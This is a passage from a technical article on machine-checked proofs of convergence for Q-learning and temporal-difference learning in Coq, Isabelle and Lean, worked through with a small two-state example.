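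Derman and Sacks use the facts in the first and third steps without explaining them, and both took considerable work to formalize. Published proofs of du Bois-Reymond's theorem assume that every term is positive, but the noise can have zero variance at some steps. This is common in Q-learning, where an entry receives no noise whenever the learner tries a different action. Vajjha and colleagues distinguish two cases, according to whether the terms are eventually all positive. It would be simpler to add $2^{-n}$ to the $n$th term. The new terms are positive and their sum is still finite, and any factors that work for them also work for the original terms, which are smaller.

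Loève's theorem depends on the fact that $\mathbb E[Z_iZ_j]=0$ for $i\ne j$. Suppose $i<j$. Given everything known at step $j$, $Z_i$ is a fixed number and $Z_j$ has mean zero, so their product has mean zero. The variance of a sum of these terms is therefore the sum of their variances, as for independent random variables.

### The probability library

CertRL's finite lists of outcomes are not enough for statements about infinite runs. Vajjha and colleagues therefore built a library of general probability theory in Coq, starting with σ-algebras, the collections of events that have probabilities. In this library, a property holds "almost surely" if it is true for every outcome in some event of probability 1. The expectation of a random variable has an optional value because it can take the form ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

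Conditional expectation was the hardest concept to define. Given a σ-algebra $\mathcal G$ of known events, $\mathbb E[f\mid\mathcal G]$ is a random variable that depends only on which events in $\mathcal G$ occur and has the same average as $f$ over every event in $\mathcal G$. In the averaging example, the conditional expectation of the reading before an attempt at "go" is 17.56, whatever happened earlier. It is less obvious that such a variable exists when $\mathcal G$ contains infinitely many events. Vajjha and colleagues treat random variables with finite variance as vectors in an infinite-dimensional space, where $\mathbb E[f\mid\mathcal G]$ is the closest point to $f$ among the variables that depend only on $\mathcal G$. They then extend the definition to other random variables by taking limits. The necessary geometry came from the Lax-Milgram project, which had also supplied CertRL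 with Banach's theorem.

Changing a conditional expectation on an event of probability zero gives another valid one, so many theorems about it hold only almost surely. Vajjha and colleagues adjusted the function they constructed so that simple facts hold everywhere, for example that a non-negative variable has a non-negative conditional expectation. Their proof of Dvoretzky's theorem uses classical axioms, including a form of the axiom of choice, and they don't know whether a constructive proof exists. To their knowledge, theirs was the first formal proof of any theorem in stochastic approximation.

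They also proved an extended version of the theorem, in which $\tau_n$, $b_n$ and $c_n$ may be random and $T_n$ may depend on more than the past estimates. The conditions on the three sequences then only have to hold with probability 1. Dvoretzky had required these random sequences to depend only on the past, but the proof never uses this, so the Coq theorem does not assume it. A corollary replaces the right-hand side of the main inequality with

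$$\max\big(\tau_n,\;(1+b_n-c_n)\,|x_n-x^*|\big)$$

This version applies directly to averaging, with $c_n=\alpha_n$. Its proof uses Abel's result, so users of the corollary no longer need to find suitable $\rho_n$ themselves.

### The Isabelle proof

Chevallier's *Verification using Formalised Mathematics and Theorem Proving of Reinforcement and Deep Learning* (2024) proves Dvoretzky's theorem in Isabelle/HOL, also following Derman and Sacks. Isabelle already had general probability spaces, conditional expectation and filtrations, but little about sequences of random variables. Chevallier therefore added the filtration that a sequence generates, a version of Kolmogorov's inequality for dependent variables, and several tests for the convergence of series. To prove du Bois-Reymond's theorem for series that contain zeros, he deletes the zeros, applies the theorem for positive terms and puts the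 zeros back, which takes five auxiliary definitions and several lemmas.

The third step of the proof no longer needs Kolmogorov's inequality. The partial sums of the $Z_n$ form a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given the past, is its current value. *Doob's Upcrossing Inequality and Martingale Convergence Theorem* (Keskin, 2024) proves in Isabelle that martingales converge with probability 1 under a condition that these sums satisfy.

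Chevallier's theorem has stronger hypotheses than the Coq version. It requires every finite product of noise terms to have a finite expectation, including all powers of a single term. The theorem doesn't need this assumption, because the proof multiplies only two noise terms at a time, and a product of two variables with finite variance always has a finite expectation. Chevallier says that informal treatments leave such assumptions unstated. The assumption excludes noise with finite variance but an infinite fourth moment, though it always holds in finite MDPs with bounded rewards, where the noise is bounded.

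His extension to random $\tau_n$, $b_n$ and $c_n$ also requires all three to be bounded and to depend only on the past. Every event of probability 1 must also contain a single outcome at which all the $\tau_n$ take their largest values on that event. Fixed numbers satisfy this condition. It would fail if a coin toss made $\tau_1$ larger on heads and $\tau_2$ larger on tails, because no single outcome would maximize both.

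A more serious problem is that the printed theorem assumes both that $X_0,\dots,X_n$ determine the noise at step $n$ and that this noise has mean zero given $X_0,\dots,X_n$. The conditional mean of a quantity that is already determined is the quantity itself, so the noise must be zero with probability 1, and the theorem as printed covers only processes without noise. The extension makes the same two assumptions. The Coq statement avoids the problem because the noise becomes known one step later. The same change should repair the Isabelle statement, since the supporting lemmas about sums of random variables already have the correct indices. Unless the Isabelle source differs from the printed text, the theorem needs this change before it can apply to learning from samples.

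Chevallier objects that the main Coq theorem treats $T_n$ as a fixed function of the past estimates and so isn't quite Dvoretzky's theorem. Vajjha and colleagues address this point in their paper, noting that Dvoretzky treated both the fixed and the random case. Their extended version covers the random case, the one that matters for Q-learning.

### Q-learning as a noisy Bellman step

For a table $q$ of action values, define

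$$(Hq)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}q(s',a')$$

This is the Bellman optimality operator for action values. It is a contraction with factor γ under the maximum norm, for the same reason as $B_*$, and its fixed point is the table $q^*$ of correct values. When the learner tries action $a$ in state $s$ at step $n$, Q-learning makes the update

$$q_{n+1}(s,a)=(1-\alpha_n)\,q_n(s,a)+\alpha_n\big[(Hq_n)(s,a)+w_n\big]$$

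where $w_n$ is the difference between the sampled value and its mean:

$$w_n=\gamma\Big(\max_{a'}q_n(s_{n+1},a')-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}q_n(s',a')\Big)$$

Given the history and the chosen action, $w_n$ has mean zero, as Dvoretzky's theorem requires, but the theorem doesn't apply to each entry on its own. Suppose the entry for "go" in A is already correct at 17.56 and all other entries are zero. The Bellman update is then only $0.9\times0.2\times17.56\approx3.16$, so even without noise the entry moves away from its correct value. The theorem allows an estimate at the target to move by at most $\tau_n$. If $\tau_n$ depended on the errors in the other entries, proving that it goes to zero would require proving that the rest of the table converges.

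Tommi Jaakkola, Michael Jordan and Satinder Singh published a proof in 1994 that deals with this. As Chevallier describes it, they use Dvoretzky's theorem to prove a more general convergence result and then check that Q-learning satisfies its conditions. The main idea can be put as follows, for step sizes of at most 1:

1. The table stays bounded. In the running example, a table that starts at zero always has entries between 0 and 20, because each update averages the old entry with a number no larger than $2+0.9\times20=20$. So no error exceeds $D=20$.
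2. For each entry, follow the noise separately. Start from $u=0$ and apply $u\leftarrow(1-\alpha_n)\,u+\alpha_nw_n$ at every update of that entry. This averages readings with mean zero, so Dvoretzky's theorem shows that $u$ goes to zero.
3. Consider the rest of the entry's error. Each update multiplies it by $1-\alpha_n$ and, because $H$ is a contraction, adds at most $\alpha_n\gamma D$. If the step sizes add up to infinity, this part eventually stays below any number larger than $\gamma D$.
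4. With γ = 0.9, all errors are therefore eventually below $0.95D$. Repeating the argument with this smaller bound gives $0.95^2D$, then $0.95^3D$, and so on. The errors go to zero.

The argument uses Dvoretzky's theorem to handle the noise and the contraction property to handle the dependence between entries. It gives no useful estimate of how long each round takes.

Watkins had his own proof, which he and Peter Dayan published in 1992. It constructs an artificial MDP from the learner's recorded steps. The correct action values of this artificial MDP are the learner's current estimates, and they approach those of the real MDP as more steps are recorded. Chevallier decided against formalizing this proof because the artificial MDP has infinitely many states and would be of little use for anything else.

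### Step sizes for each state-action pair

An entry changes only when the learner tries its action in its state. Write $\alpha_n(s,a)$ for the step size if the learner tries $a$ in $s$ at step $n$, and 0 otherwise. In the corollary of the extended theorem, $\alpha_n(s,a)$ takes the place of $c_n$, so the condition on $c_n$ becomes

$$\sum_n\alpha_n(s,a)=\infty\quad\text{with probability 1, for every pair }(s,a)$$

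These sums are random even if the step sizes are fixed in advance, because the learner's path is random. Q-learning therefore needs the extended version of the theorem.

A step size based on visit counts makes the condition easy to check. If the learner uses $1/k$ the $k$th time it tries action $a$ in state $s$, the step sizes for that pair sum to $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$, which is infinite as long as it tries the pair infinitely often, regardless of when the visits occur. The squares of the step sizes sum to at most about 1.64 on every run, so the noise condition also holds.

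A global step size is $\alpha_n=1/n$ at step $n$, whatever the learner tries. Suppose the learner tries "go" in A only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It tries "go" infinitely often, but the step sizes for this entry are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …, the same sequence that made the average stall in the earlier example. If the learner tried "go" at least once in every ten steps, the step sizes would sum to at least $\tfrac1{10}+\tfrac1{20}+\tfrac1{30}+\dots$, which is infinite. A proof for global step sizes therefore needs a theorem about how often the learner visits each pair. With step sizes based on visit counts, it is enough that the learner visits each pair infinitely often. In the running example, both kinds of step size still require fresh starts in A.

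Chevallier's Isabelle model of Q-learning has one global sequence of step sizes between 0 and 1 that satisfies the Robbins-Monro condition. It allows any path that is possible in the MDP and assumes nothing about visits. These assumptions don't imply convergence. On the path that stays in A forever, the entry for "go" remains 0. The entry for "stay" converges to 10 instead of the correct 16.80, so Q-learning fails even for the pair that the learner tries at every step. The model also allows the path on which the learner tries "go" forever and it always fails. This path has probability zero, but the model doesn't include the probabilities needed to exclude it. A correct convergence theorem would have to add a probability distribution over paths and the condition on $\alpha_n(s,a)$.

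### What is proved about Q-learning

Chevallier doesn't prove that Q-learning converges, but he describes his work as very close to a proof and considers Dvoretzky's theorem sufficient for formalizing the rest of Jaakkola's argument. His assessment seems optimistic, because assumptions about paths and visits are missing and the printed theorem has a problem with its noise.

The Coq development CertRL (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) covers only value and policy iteration. In their 2022 paper on Dvoretzky's theorem, Vajjha and colleagues say only that they plan to complete a formal proof for Q-learning. Vajjha's dissertation from the same year has a part on learning without a model, which covers Dvoretzky's theorem, its variants and the probability library, but the dissertation has no section on the convergence of Q-learning.

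Development continued after that. In *FormalML*, their Rocq forum announcement of the library, Avi, Barry and Koundinya report proofs of the martingale convergence theorem and the optional stopping theorem, which concerns the fairness of a game that a player can leave early. They don't mention Q-learning. IBM's *FormalML* code repository describes itself as an alpha release of an active research project, and its front page lists no individual theorems. It is unconfirmed whether the repository has since gained a Q-learning proof.

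Zhang wrote in late 2025 that nobody had formalized a proof of Q-learning's convergence based on Dvoretzky's theorem. His own Lean proof uses the Robbins-Siegmund theorem instead, and he calls the version of Q-learning that a Dvoretzky-based proof would cover "arguably outdated".

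## Q-learning and temporal difference learning in Lean

The version of Q-learning that Zhang calls outdated bases its step sizes on visit counts. Zhang's own theorems cover a learner that uses one global sequence of step sizes, as practitioners do, and learns from only a single stream of experience, in which each transition starts where the previous one ended.

### The theorems

For Q-learning, let the sets of states and actions be finite, let γ be below 1, and let the learner choose its actions by a fixed policy π, called the behaviour policy. Zhang proves that if

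- the Markov chain of state-action pairs $(s_t,a_t)$ is irreducible and aperiodic, and
- the step sizes are $\alpha_t=1/(t+2)^\nu$ with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1,

then the table converges with probability 1 to the table $q^*$ of optimal action values.

A chain is irreducible if it can get from every element to every other in some number of steps. It is aperiodic if, for each element, the possible return times have no common divisor above 1. A chain that alternates between two elements is not aperiodic, because it returns to each only after an even number of steps. Irreducibility here applies to state-action pairs, so the behaviour policy must give every action a positive probability in every state.

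In linear TD, each state $s$ has a vector of features $x(s)$, and the estimate of its value is $x(s)^\top w$. After each transition from $s$ to $s'$, the learner adjusts the weights:

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w+\alpha_t\big[r_\pi(s)+\gamma\,x(s')^\top w-x(s)^\top w\big]\,x(s)$$

Zhang's theorem uses the same step sizes and assumes that the chain of states under π is irreducible and aperiodic. It also requires the matrix $X$ with rows $x(s)^\top$ to have full column rank, which means that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. The weights then converge with probability 1 to the TD fixed point

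$$w^*=-M^{-1}c,\qquad M=X^\top D(\gamma P-I)X,\qquad c=X^\top D\,r_\pi$$

where $P$ is the transition matrix under π and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of long-run visit frequencies. At $w^*$, the updates average to zero over the long run. If every state has its own feature, $X$ is the identity matrix and $w^*$ is the value function $V^\pi$. With fewer features, $w^*$ is generally only an approximation.

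Zhang also proves versions of both theorems for independent samples. In the TD version, each update draws a fresh state from the long-run distribution and then a successor. Independent sampling allows any step sizes that satisfy the Robbins-Monro condition, including $1/(t+2)$, which the single-stream version excludes. An agent acting in an environment doesn't normally get such samples, so the single-stream theorems are more useful.

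### The running example

In Zhang's model every state has the same actions, so B must have both "stay" and "go", with identical effects. Suppose the learner chooses between the two actions by tossing a fair coin at every step. The chain can never return from B to A, so it is not irreducible and the theorem does not apply.

Its conclusion fails too. A learner that starts in A leaves with probability 0.4 at each step, so it spends 2.5 steps there on average, and the entries for A never change after it leaves. If the table starts at zero, B's entries are still zero when the learner arrives there, so the entry for "go" never reflects B's rewards. Staying raises the entry for "stay", while a failed attempt to go pulls the entry for "go" towards 0.9 times the larger of the two. The entry for "go" therefore never exceeds the one for "stay", although going is the better action. Drawing independent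 samples from the long-run distribution doesn't help, because A has probability zero under it.

Now let both actions in B still earn 2 but lead back to A with probability 0.1. The optimal values become

$$V(A)=0.9\,\big(0.8\,V(B)+0.2\,V(A)\big)\approx15.82,\qquad V(B)=2+0.9\,\big(0.1\,V(A)+0.9\,V(B)\big)\approx18.02$$

Staying once in A before going is worth 15.24, so "go" is still optimal. Under the fair-coin policy, the transition matrix for the states (A, B) is

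$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

Each of the four state-action pairs can reach every other within two steps, so the chain is irreducible. Each pair can follow itself directly, so the chain is aperiodic. The theorem therefore applies. With probability 1, the entries for A converge to 15.24 for "stay" and 15.82 for "go", and both entries for B converge to 18.02.

Adding the return changed the problem, since A was worth 17.56 before. One could instead preserve the original values by occasionally restarting the learner in A, while still using B as the successor in the update before each restart. The Lean theorem for a single stream does not directly cover this, because the transition after a restart would not start where the last one ended.

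The modified example also shows what linear TD converges to. Over the long run, the coin-tossing agent spends 20% of its time in A and 80% in B. The true values of its policy are 14.82 in A and 17.55 in B. With a single feature that is 1 in A and 2 in B, $M=-0.412$ and $c=3.3$, so $w^*\approx8.01$ and the estimates converge to 8.01 and 16.02. Minimizing the squared error, weighted by visit frequency, would give $w\approx9.13$, so linear TD doesn't find the best fit this feature allows. The theorem guarantees convergence to $w^*$ but doesn't bound the distance between the resulting estimates and the true values.

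The TD theorem also simplifies the rewards. The learner receives $r_\pi(s)$, the average reward under the policy, so every visit to A earns exactly 0.5, whereas a real learner would earn 1 or 0 depending on the coin. The theorem can cover this case if it is applied to the chain of state-action pairs, with features that ignore the action. The pair then determines the reward, and $M$, $c$ and the fixed point stay the same.

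### Runs and mixing

Zhang's Lean definition of a learning algorithm contains no random numbers. It takes an infinite sequence of transitions ω and computes the estimates along it:

$$w_{n+1}(\omega)=w_n(\omega)+\alpha_n\,\text{update}\big(w_n(\omega),\,\omega_{n+1}\big)$$

All the randomness is in the choice of ω. Zhang constructs the probability measure on these sequences with the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which Etienne Marion had already formalized for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. For linear TD, each entry of ω is a pair of consecutive states, so it contains all the data for one update.

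The proof next requires that the chain gradually forget where it started. A transition matrix satisfies Doeblin minorization if there are a number ε > 0 and a probability distribution μ such that

$$P(i,j)\ge\varepsilon\,\mu(j)\quad\text{for all }i\text{ and }j$$

Each step then works as if, with probability ε, the chain ignored its current position and drew a new one from μ. The modified example satisfies the condition with ε = 0.5 and μ = (0.2, 0.8). In fact,

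$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}=0.5\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}+0.5\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

so at each step the agent's next state is either a fresh draw from μ or the same state as before, with probability 1/2 each.

Not every irreducible and aperiodic chain satisfies the condition in one step, but Zhang proves that some power of its transition matrix always does. Under minorization, one step of the chain multiplies the distance between any two distributions by at most 1 − ε, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences. Banach's theorem, which earlier gave the Bellman operators their fixed points, now gives the chain a unique stationary distribution, one that a further step leaves unchanged. It also shows that the distribution after $k$ steps approaches the stationary one geometrically. Starting from A, the probability of being in A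 is 0.6 after one step, 0.4 after two and 0.3 after three, and in general

$$0.2+0.8\times0.5^k$$

### A Lyapunov function for each algorithm

Zhang writes both algorithms in the form

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\alpha_t\big(F(w_t,Y_{t+1})-w_t\big)$$

where $Y_{t+1}$ is the observed transition. Let $f(w)$ be the average of $F(w,Y)$ over the stationary distribution. If every update used $f$ instead of $F$, there would be no noise.

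For Q-learning, an update changes only one entry, so the average change in an entry is proportional to how often the learner visits it. With $H$ for the Bellman optimality operator on action values and $d(s,a)$ for the long-run frequency of a pair,

$$f(q)(s,a)=q(s,a)+d(s,a)\,\big[(Hq)(s,a)-q(s,a)\big]$$

Visit frequencies are therefore already part of $f$, and Zhang doesn't need a separate proof that the step sizes of each entry add up to infinity, as an argument from Dvoretzky's theorem would. Averaging an entry with its Bellman update shrinks its error less than the full update would. If $d_{\min}$ is the smallest frequency, the largest error shrinks by the factor

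$$\gamma'=1-(1-\gamma)\,d_{\min}$$

In the modified example, the coin-tossing learner visits each of A's two state-action pairs 10% of the time and each of B's two 40% of the time. So $d_{\min}=0.1$ and $\gamma'=0.99$, which is much closer to 1 than $\gamma=0.9$.

A Lyapunov function φ measures the error of the whole estimate by one non-negative number, which the average update must reduce. The main requirement is that for some η > 0,

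$$\big\langle\nabla\varphi(w-w^*),\,f(w)-w\big\rangle\le-\eta\,\varphi(w-w^*)$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which $\varphi$ changes in the direction of the average update. Zhang uses $\varphi(x)=\tfrac12\|x\|_p^2$, where $\|x\|_p=(\sum_i|x_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and chooses $p$ separately for each algorithm.

For linear TD, $p=2$ works. Here $f(w)-w=M(w-w^*)$, so the requirement is that $u^\top Mu$ be negative for every non-zero $u$. Writing $v=Xu$ and $d(s)$ for the long-run frequency of state $s$,

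$$u^\top Mu=\sum_s d(s)\,v(s)\,\big[\gamma\,(Pv)(s)-v(s)\big]\le-(1-\gamma)\sum_s d(s)\,v(s)^2$$

The inequality holds because averaging over next states can't increase the mean square of $v$ under the stationary distribution. The sum on the right is positive because irreducibility makes every $d(s)$ positive and full column rank ensures that $v$ is not zero everywhere. The argument requires $d$ to be the stationary distribution of the policy under evaluation, so it does not cover linear TD with data from a different policy.

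For Q-learning, the natural measure of error is the maximum norm, since $f$ shrinks it. But the proof also has to approximate φ by a linear function plus a small quadratic error, and the maximum norm has kinks where two entries tie for the largest. The $p$-norms with $p\ge2$ avoid this problem after squaring, and for large $p$ they are close to the maximum norm. For a table with $N$ entries,

$$\|x\|_\infty\le\|x\|_p\le N^{1/p}\,\|x\|_\infty$$

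Let $e=q-q^*$. Splitting $f(q)-q$ into $f(q)-q^*$ and $-e$, and applying Hölder's inequality to the first part, gives

$$\begin{aligned}\big\langle\nabla\tfrac12\|e\|_p^2,\,f(q)-q\big\rangle&\le\|e\|_p\,\|f(q)-q^*\|_p-\|e\|_p^2\\&\le-\big(1-\gamma'N^{1/p}\big)\,\|e\|_p^2\end{aligned}$$

Since $\gamma'<1$, the bracket is positive for large enough $p$. In the modified example, where $N=4$ and $\gamma'=0.99$, the smallest whole number that works is $p=138$. The algorithm never computes this norm, so the large exponent adds no computation.

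### The Robbins-Siegmund theorem

Suppose for now that the noise in each step has mean zero given the past, as it does with independent samples. Expanding φ around the current estimate gives, from some step onward,

$$\varphi(w_{n+1}-w^*)\le(1-C_1\alpha_n)\,\varphi(w_n-w^*)+\big\langle\nabla\varphi(w_n-w^*),\,e_{n+1}\big\rangle+C_2\alpha_n^2$$

where $e_{n+1}$ is the noise, already multiplied by the step size. The first term on the right comes from the Lyapunov condition and the last from the quadratic error. The bound holds on almost every individual run, and probability enters only in the next step, which takes the expectation given the past. The middle term then disappears.

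What remains fits a special case of a theorem that Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1971. Let $z_n$ be non-negative random variables with finite expectations, each determined by the events up to step $n$. Let $T_n$ satisfy the Robbins-Monro condition, and suppose that for some constant $C\ge0$

$$\mathbb E[z_{n+1}\mid\mathcal F_n]\le(1-T_n)\,z_n+C\,T_n^2$$

Then $z_n$ converges to zero with probability 1. A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value, and $z_n$ is one except for the small term $CT_n^2$.

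A short argument on paper explains why this is true. Add to $z_n$ all the increases that are still to come:

$$R_n=z_n+C\sum_{k\ge n}T_k^2,\qquad\mathbb E[R_{n+1}\mid\mathcal F_n]\le R_n-T_nz_n$$

So $R_n$ is a non-negative supermartingale and therefore converges with probability 1. The added sum goes to zero, so $z_n$ converges too. Taking expectations and summing the inequalities shows that $\sum_nT_nz_n$ has a finite expectation. If $z_n$ converged to a positive number, this sum would be infinite, because the $T_n$ add up to infinity. The limit must therefore be zero.

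With $z_n=\varphi(w_n-w^*)$ and $T_n=C_1\alpha_n$, this proves both theorems for independent samples. The expectation is automatically finite because a finite MDP allows only finitely many possible estimates after $n$ transitions. Because φ covers the whole table at once, the proof doesn't need the repeated rounds of the argument based on Dvoretzky's theorem.

### Grouping correlated samples

In a single stream of experience, the noise does not have mean zero given the past. An agent in B stays in B at the next step with probability 0.9, whereas the long-run frequency of B is 0.8. The next update after a visit to B is therefore more likely than average to concern B again.

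Zhang deals with this by a technique from Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Almost Sure Convergence Rates and Concentration of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*. The idea is to group the steps into blocks and treat each block as one large step. Let block $m$ run from step $t_m$ up to, but not including, step $t_{m+1}$, and let $\beta_m$ be the sum of its step sizes. Then

$$w_{t_{m+1}}=w_{t_m}+\beta_m\big(f(w_{t_m})-w_{t_m}\big)+\text{noise}$$

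Qian and colleagues split the noise into three parts:

- Fluctuation is the difference between the updates in the block and their expected values at its start, with the weights held at $w_{t_m}$. It has mean zero given the past and is at most a constant times $\beta_m$.
- Drift comes from the weights changing during the block. They move by an amount proportional to $\beta_m$, and the effect on the updates over the whole block is of order $\beta_m^2$.
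- Bias is the difference between those expected values and the long-run average.

The constants in these bounds also grow with the current error, but only in a way that the Lyapunov function can absorb.

Mixing keeps the bias small. In the modified example, an agent that starts a block in A has an excess probability of $0.8\times0.5^k$ of being in A after $k$ steps. Summed over all $k\ge1$, the excess is 0.8 visits, however long the block. The bias of a whole block is therefore at most a constant times its first step size, $\alpha_{t_m}$. The special case of the Robbins-Siegmund theorem allows extra errors of order $\beta_m^2$, so the blocks have to satisfy

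$$\alpha_{t_m}\le C\,\beta_m^2$$

The fluctuation now serves as the mean-zero noise, so by the theorem the estimates at the starts of the blocks converge. The amount the estimates move within a block tends to zero, so the whole sequence converges.

### Where 2/3 comes from

Suppose $\beta_m$ shrinks like $m^{-c}$. The Robbins-Monro condition for the blocks requires $\sum_m\beta_m^2<\infty$, so $c>1/2$. But if $c$ is too large, $\beta_m^2$ falls below the size of a single step.

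To find that limit, add up the step sizes before block $m$ in two ways. Step by step, the sum grows like $t_m^{1-\nu}$, and block by block it grows like $m^{1-c}$. Hence $t_m$ grows like $m^{(1-c)/(1-\nu)}$, and the first step size in the block behaves like

$$\alpha_{t_m}\approx t_m^{-\nu}\approx m^{-\nu(1-c)/(1-\nu)}$$

up to constant factors. This must shrink at least as fast as $\beta_m^2\approx m^{-2c}$, so

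$$\frac{\nu(1-c)}{1-\nu}\ge2c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c\le\frac{\nu}{2-\nu}$$

A value of $c$ above 1/2 is possible only if $\nu/(2-\nu)>1/2$, which means $\nu>2/3$. For $\nu=0.8$ the limit is 2/3, so $c=0.6$ works, and the thousandth block then contains roughly a hundred steps. For $\nu=0.6$ the limit is about 0.43, and no choice of $c$ meets both conditions.

Independent samples have no bias, so each block can be a single step and the restriction disappears. Learning from a single stream may still converge for ν between 1/2 and 2/3. Zhang calls the restriction an artifact of the proof technique and says that a proof for this range would need either extending the technique or using a different method. Qian and colleagues prove the case ν = 1 on paper with a slightly different sequence of blocks, and Zhang expects formalizing it to be straightforward. In Zhang's code repository, *RL Theory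 in Lean*, the lemma that constructs suitable blocks for a given family of step sizes is separate from the general convergence theorem, so a new family should mainly require a new lemma of this kind.

The new idea was to shrink the blocks. In their 1996 book, Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis used blocks of constant length in a proof for linear updates without a constant term, where the noise vanishes at the solution. They described this restriction as a matter of presentation and said the general proof was similar. Qian and colleagues disagree because, with a constant term, each constant-length block adds an error of fixed size. These errors sum to infinity, so the Robbins-Siegmund theorem no longer applies.

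### The proof that Zhang avoided, and the cost of the one he chose

The standard proofs for these algorithms use differential equations. When the steps are small, the learner's updates resemble Euler's method for solving

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=f(w)-w$$

This approach requires showing that every solution of the equation approaches $w^*$ and that the noisy estimates eventually stay close to solutions. Zhang judged in November 2025 that it was not ready for formalization, mainly because Mathlib had very few results on differential equations and control theory. He also thinks such proofs are easy to get wrong.

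This choice narrows the theorem because it adds the limit on ν and the assumption of aperiodicity, which the proof uses to get geometric mixing. Qian and colleagues mention a differential-equation theorem by Shuze Liu and colleagues that needs only the law of large numbers for the samples. A chain that alternates between two states satisfies that law, since it spends half its time in each, but its distribution never converges. Zhang considers the theorem by Liu and colleagues the most plausible of this type to formalize.

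The hardest part of the Lean project was a fact about conditional expectation that most papers would state without proof. Write $G(w,y)=F(w,y)-w$ for the update before multiplication by the step size. Then for any step $t$ in block $m$,

$$\mathbb E\big[G(w_{t_m},Y_{t+1})\mid\mathcal F_{t_m}\big]=\sum_yP_Y^{\,t+1-t_m}(Y_{t_m},y)\,G(w_{t_m},y)$$

where $P_Y$ is the transition matrix of the samples. To predict a later update, one takes the distribution of the sample that many steps ahead and averages. In the modified example, an agent now in A will be in A two steps later with probability 0.4, so an average over the state at that time gives A the weight 0.4 and B the weight 0.6.

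The Lean proof of this identity takes about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project. Mathlib's abstract definition of conditional expectation doesn't immediately give a formula for computing it. The Ionescu-Tulcea construction also allows the next step to depend on the entire past, so Zhang had to work through its details and simplify them for a Markov chain. FoML, a Lean project on how well machine learning models generalize to new data, avoids conditional expectation with a custom proof. Zhang could hardly do the same, because the Robbins-Siegmund theorem is a statement about conditional expectations.

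### Convergence rates

The Lean theorems give no indication of how long learning takes. Qian and colleagues prove on paper that, for ν strictly between 2/3 and 1,

$$t^{\zeta}\,\|w_t-w^*\|^2\to0\quad\text{with probability 1, for every positive }\zeta<\tfrac32\nu-1$$

For ν = 0.8, the exponent ζ can be anything below 0.2, so the guaranteed error bound shrinks slightly more slowly than $t^{-0.1}$. At that rate, each further decimal digit of accuracy would take about ten billion times as many steps. Qian and colleagues don't claim that their exponent is the best possible, and actual errors can shrink much faster.

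Learning can still be very slow with the step sizes in the Lean theorem. In the modified example, once "go" is the better action in the table, the average update multiplies the slowest part of the error by $1-0.028\,\alpha_t$. Ignoring noise, a table that starts at zero needs about 90 million steps at ν = 0.8 to bring the value of A within 0.1 of the correct one. At ν = 0.7 it needs about 750,000, because the step sizes shrink more slowly. A larger constant in front of the step sizes would speed up learning, but Zhang's theorem for a single stream fixes it at 1.

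Zhang writes that the framework can produce mean-square convergence rates for independent samples almost immediately by taking expectations in the recursive error bound. Rates that hold with probability 1 need a sharper version of the Robbins-Siegmund theorem, and bounds on the probability of large errors need Hoeffding's lemma. He describes these extensions as straightforward. Reservoir's *RL-Theory* (2026), the entry for his code in Lean's package index, lists one version, released in August 2026. The main results listed in the repository include no convergence rates.

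### Lean work on neighbouring problems

*The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) comes with a Lean 4 formalization of its targeted rate results for smooth convex objectives. Stochastic gradient descent is related to Q-learning, but its updates are noisy gradients of a function to be minimized. Qian and colleagues point out that many reinforcement learning updates aren't gradients of any function and that their samples are correlated. A rate for gradient descent therefore doesn't transfer to Q-learning.

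Other Lean work concerns bandit problems, where the learner's choice affects its immediate reward but not the situations it faces later. Theorems about these problems usually bound regret, the total reward lost compared with always making the best choice. Regret measures performance during learning, whereas Zhang's theorems concern only the eventual estimates.

*Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026), a materials science paper, includes a Lean proof of a regret bound for OFUL, an algorithm that models rewards as a linear function of $d$ features and chooses optimistically among the options. The bound says that regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than

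$$d\,\sqrt{T\log T}$$

so the average loss per round goes to zero. The development has 1,826 lines and no unfinished proofs, but it assumes 12 results from matrix analysis as axioms because Mathlib doesn't yet contain them. They include the Woodbury identity, a standard formula for updating the inverse of a matrix. The assumptions are conventional, but what Lean has checked is that the paper's results follow from them, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof from Mathlib's foundations.

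*An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial $m$-Set Bandits* (2026) also comes with a Lean formalization. Its learner picks $m$ options each round and an adversary sets the losses, so there is no Markov chain and no fixed distribution to learn. The proof techniques have little in common with Zhang's.

None of these developments covers policy gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy's parameters to increase its expected reward. Zhang expects them to require major changes to his framework. He expects the same of SARSA, which estimates the action values of the policy it is currently following, and of Q-learning with a behaviour policy that changes during learning. In all three, the learner's estimates or parameters influence which actions it takes and therefore which transitions it sees next. The transition matrix changes from step to step, so the samples no longer come from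 one chain with a single stationary distribution. The framework therefore doesn't cover even the common practice of usually taking the action with the highest current estimate and occasionally a random one.

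## What a machine-checked theorem still takes on trust

Lean's kernel has checked every step of Zhang's proof that Q-learning converges, but as Zhang explains, only a human expert can judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The expert can skip the proofs but has to check the definitions, hypotheses and axioms, because a mistake in any of them can mean that a valid proof establishes the wrong theorem.

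### Reading the formal statement

The Lean version of Zhang's theorem about linear TD, as printed in the paper, shows only the step sizes and the update rule. The other assumptions, such as irreducibility and full column rank, must come from "spec", the object that describes the learning problem, or from declarations earlier in the file. Lean assembles the complete statement in a step called elaboration, before it checks the proof.

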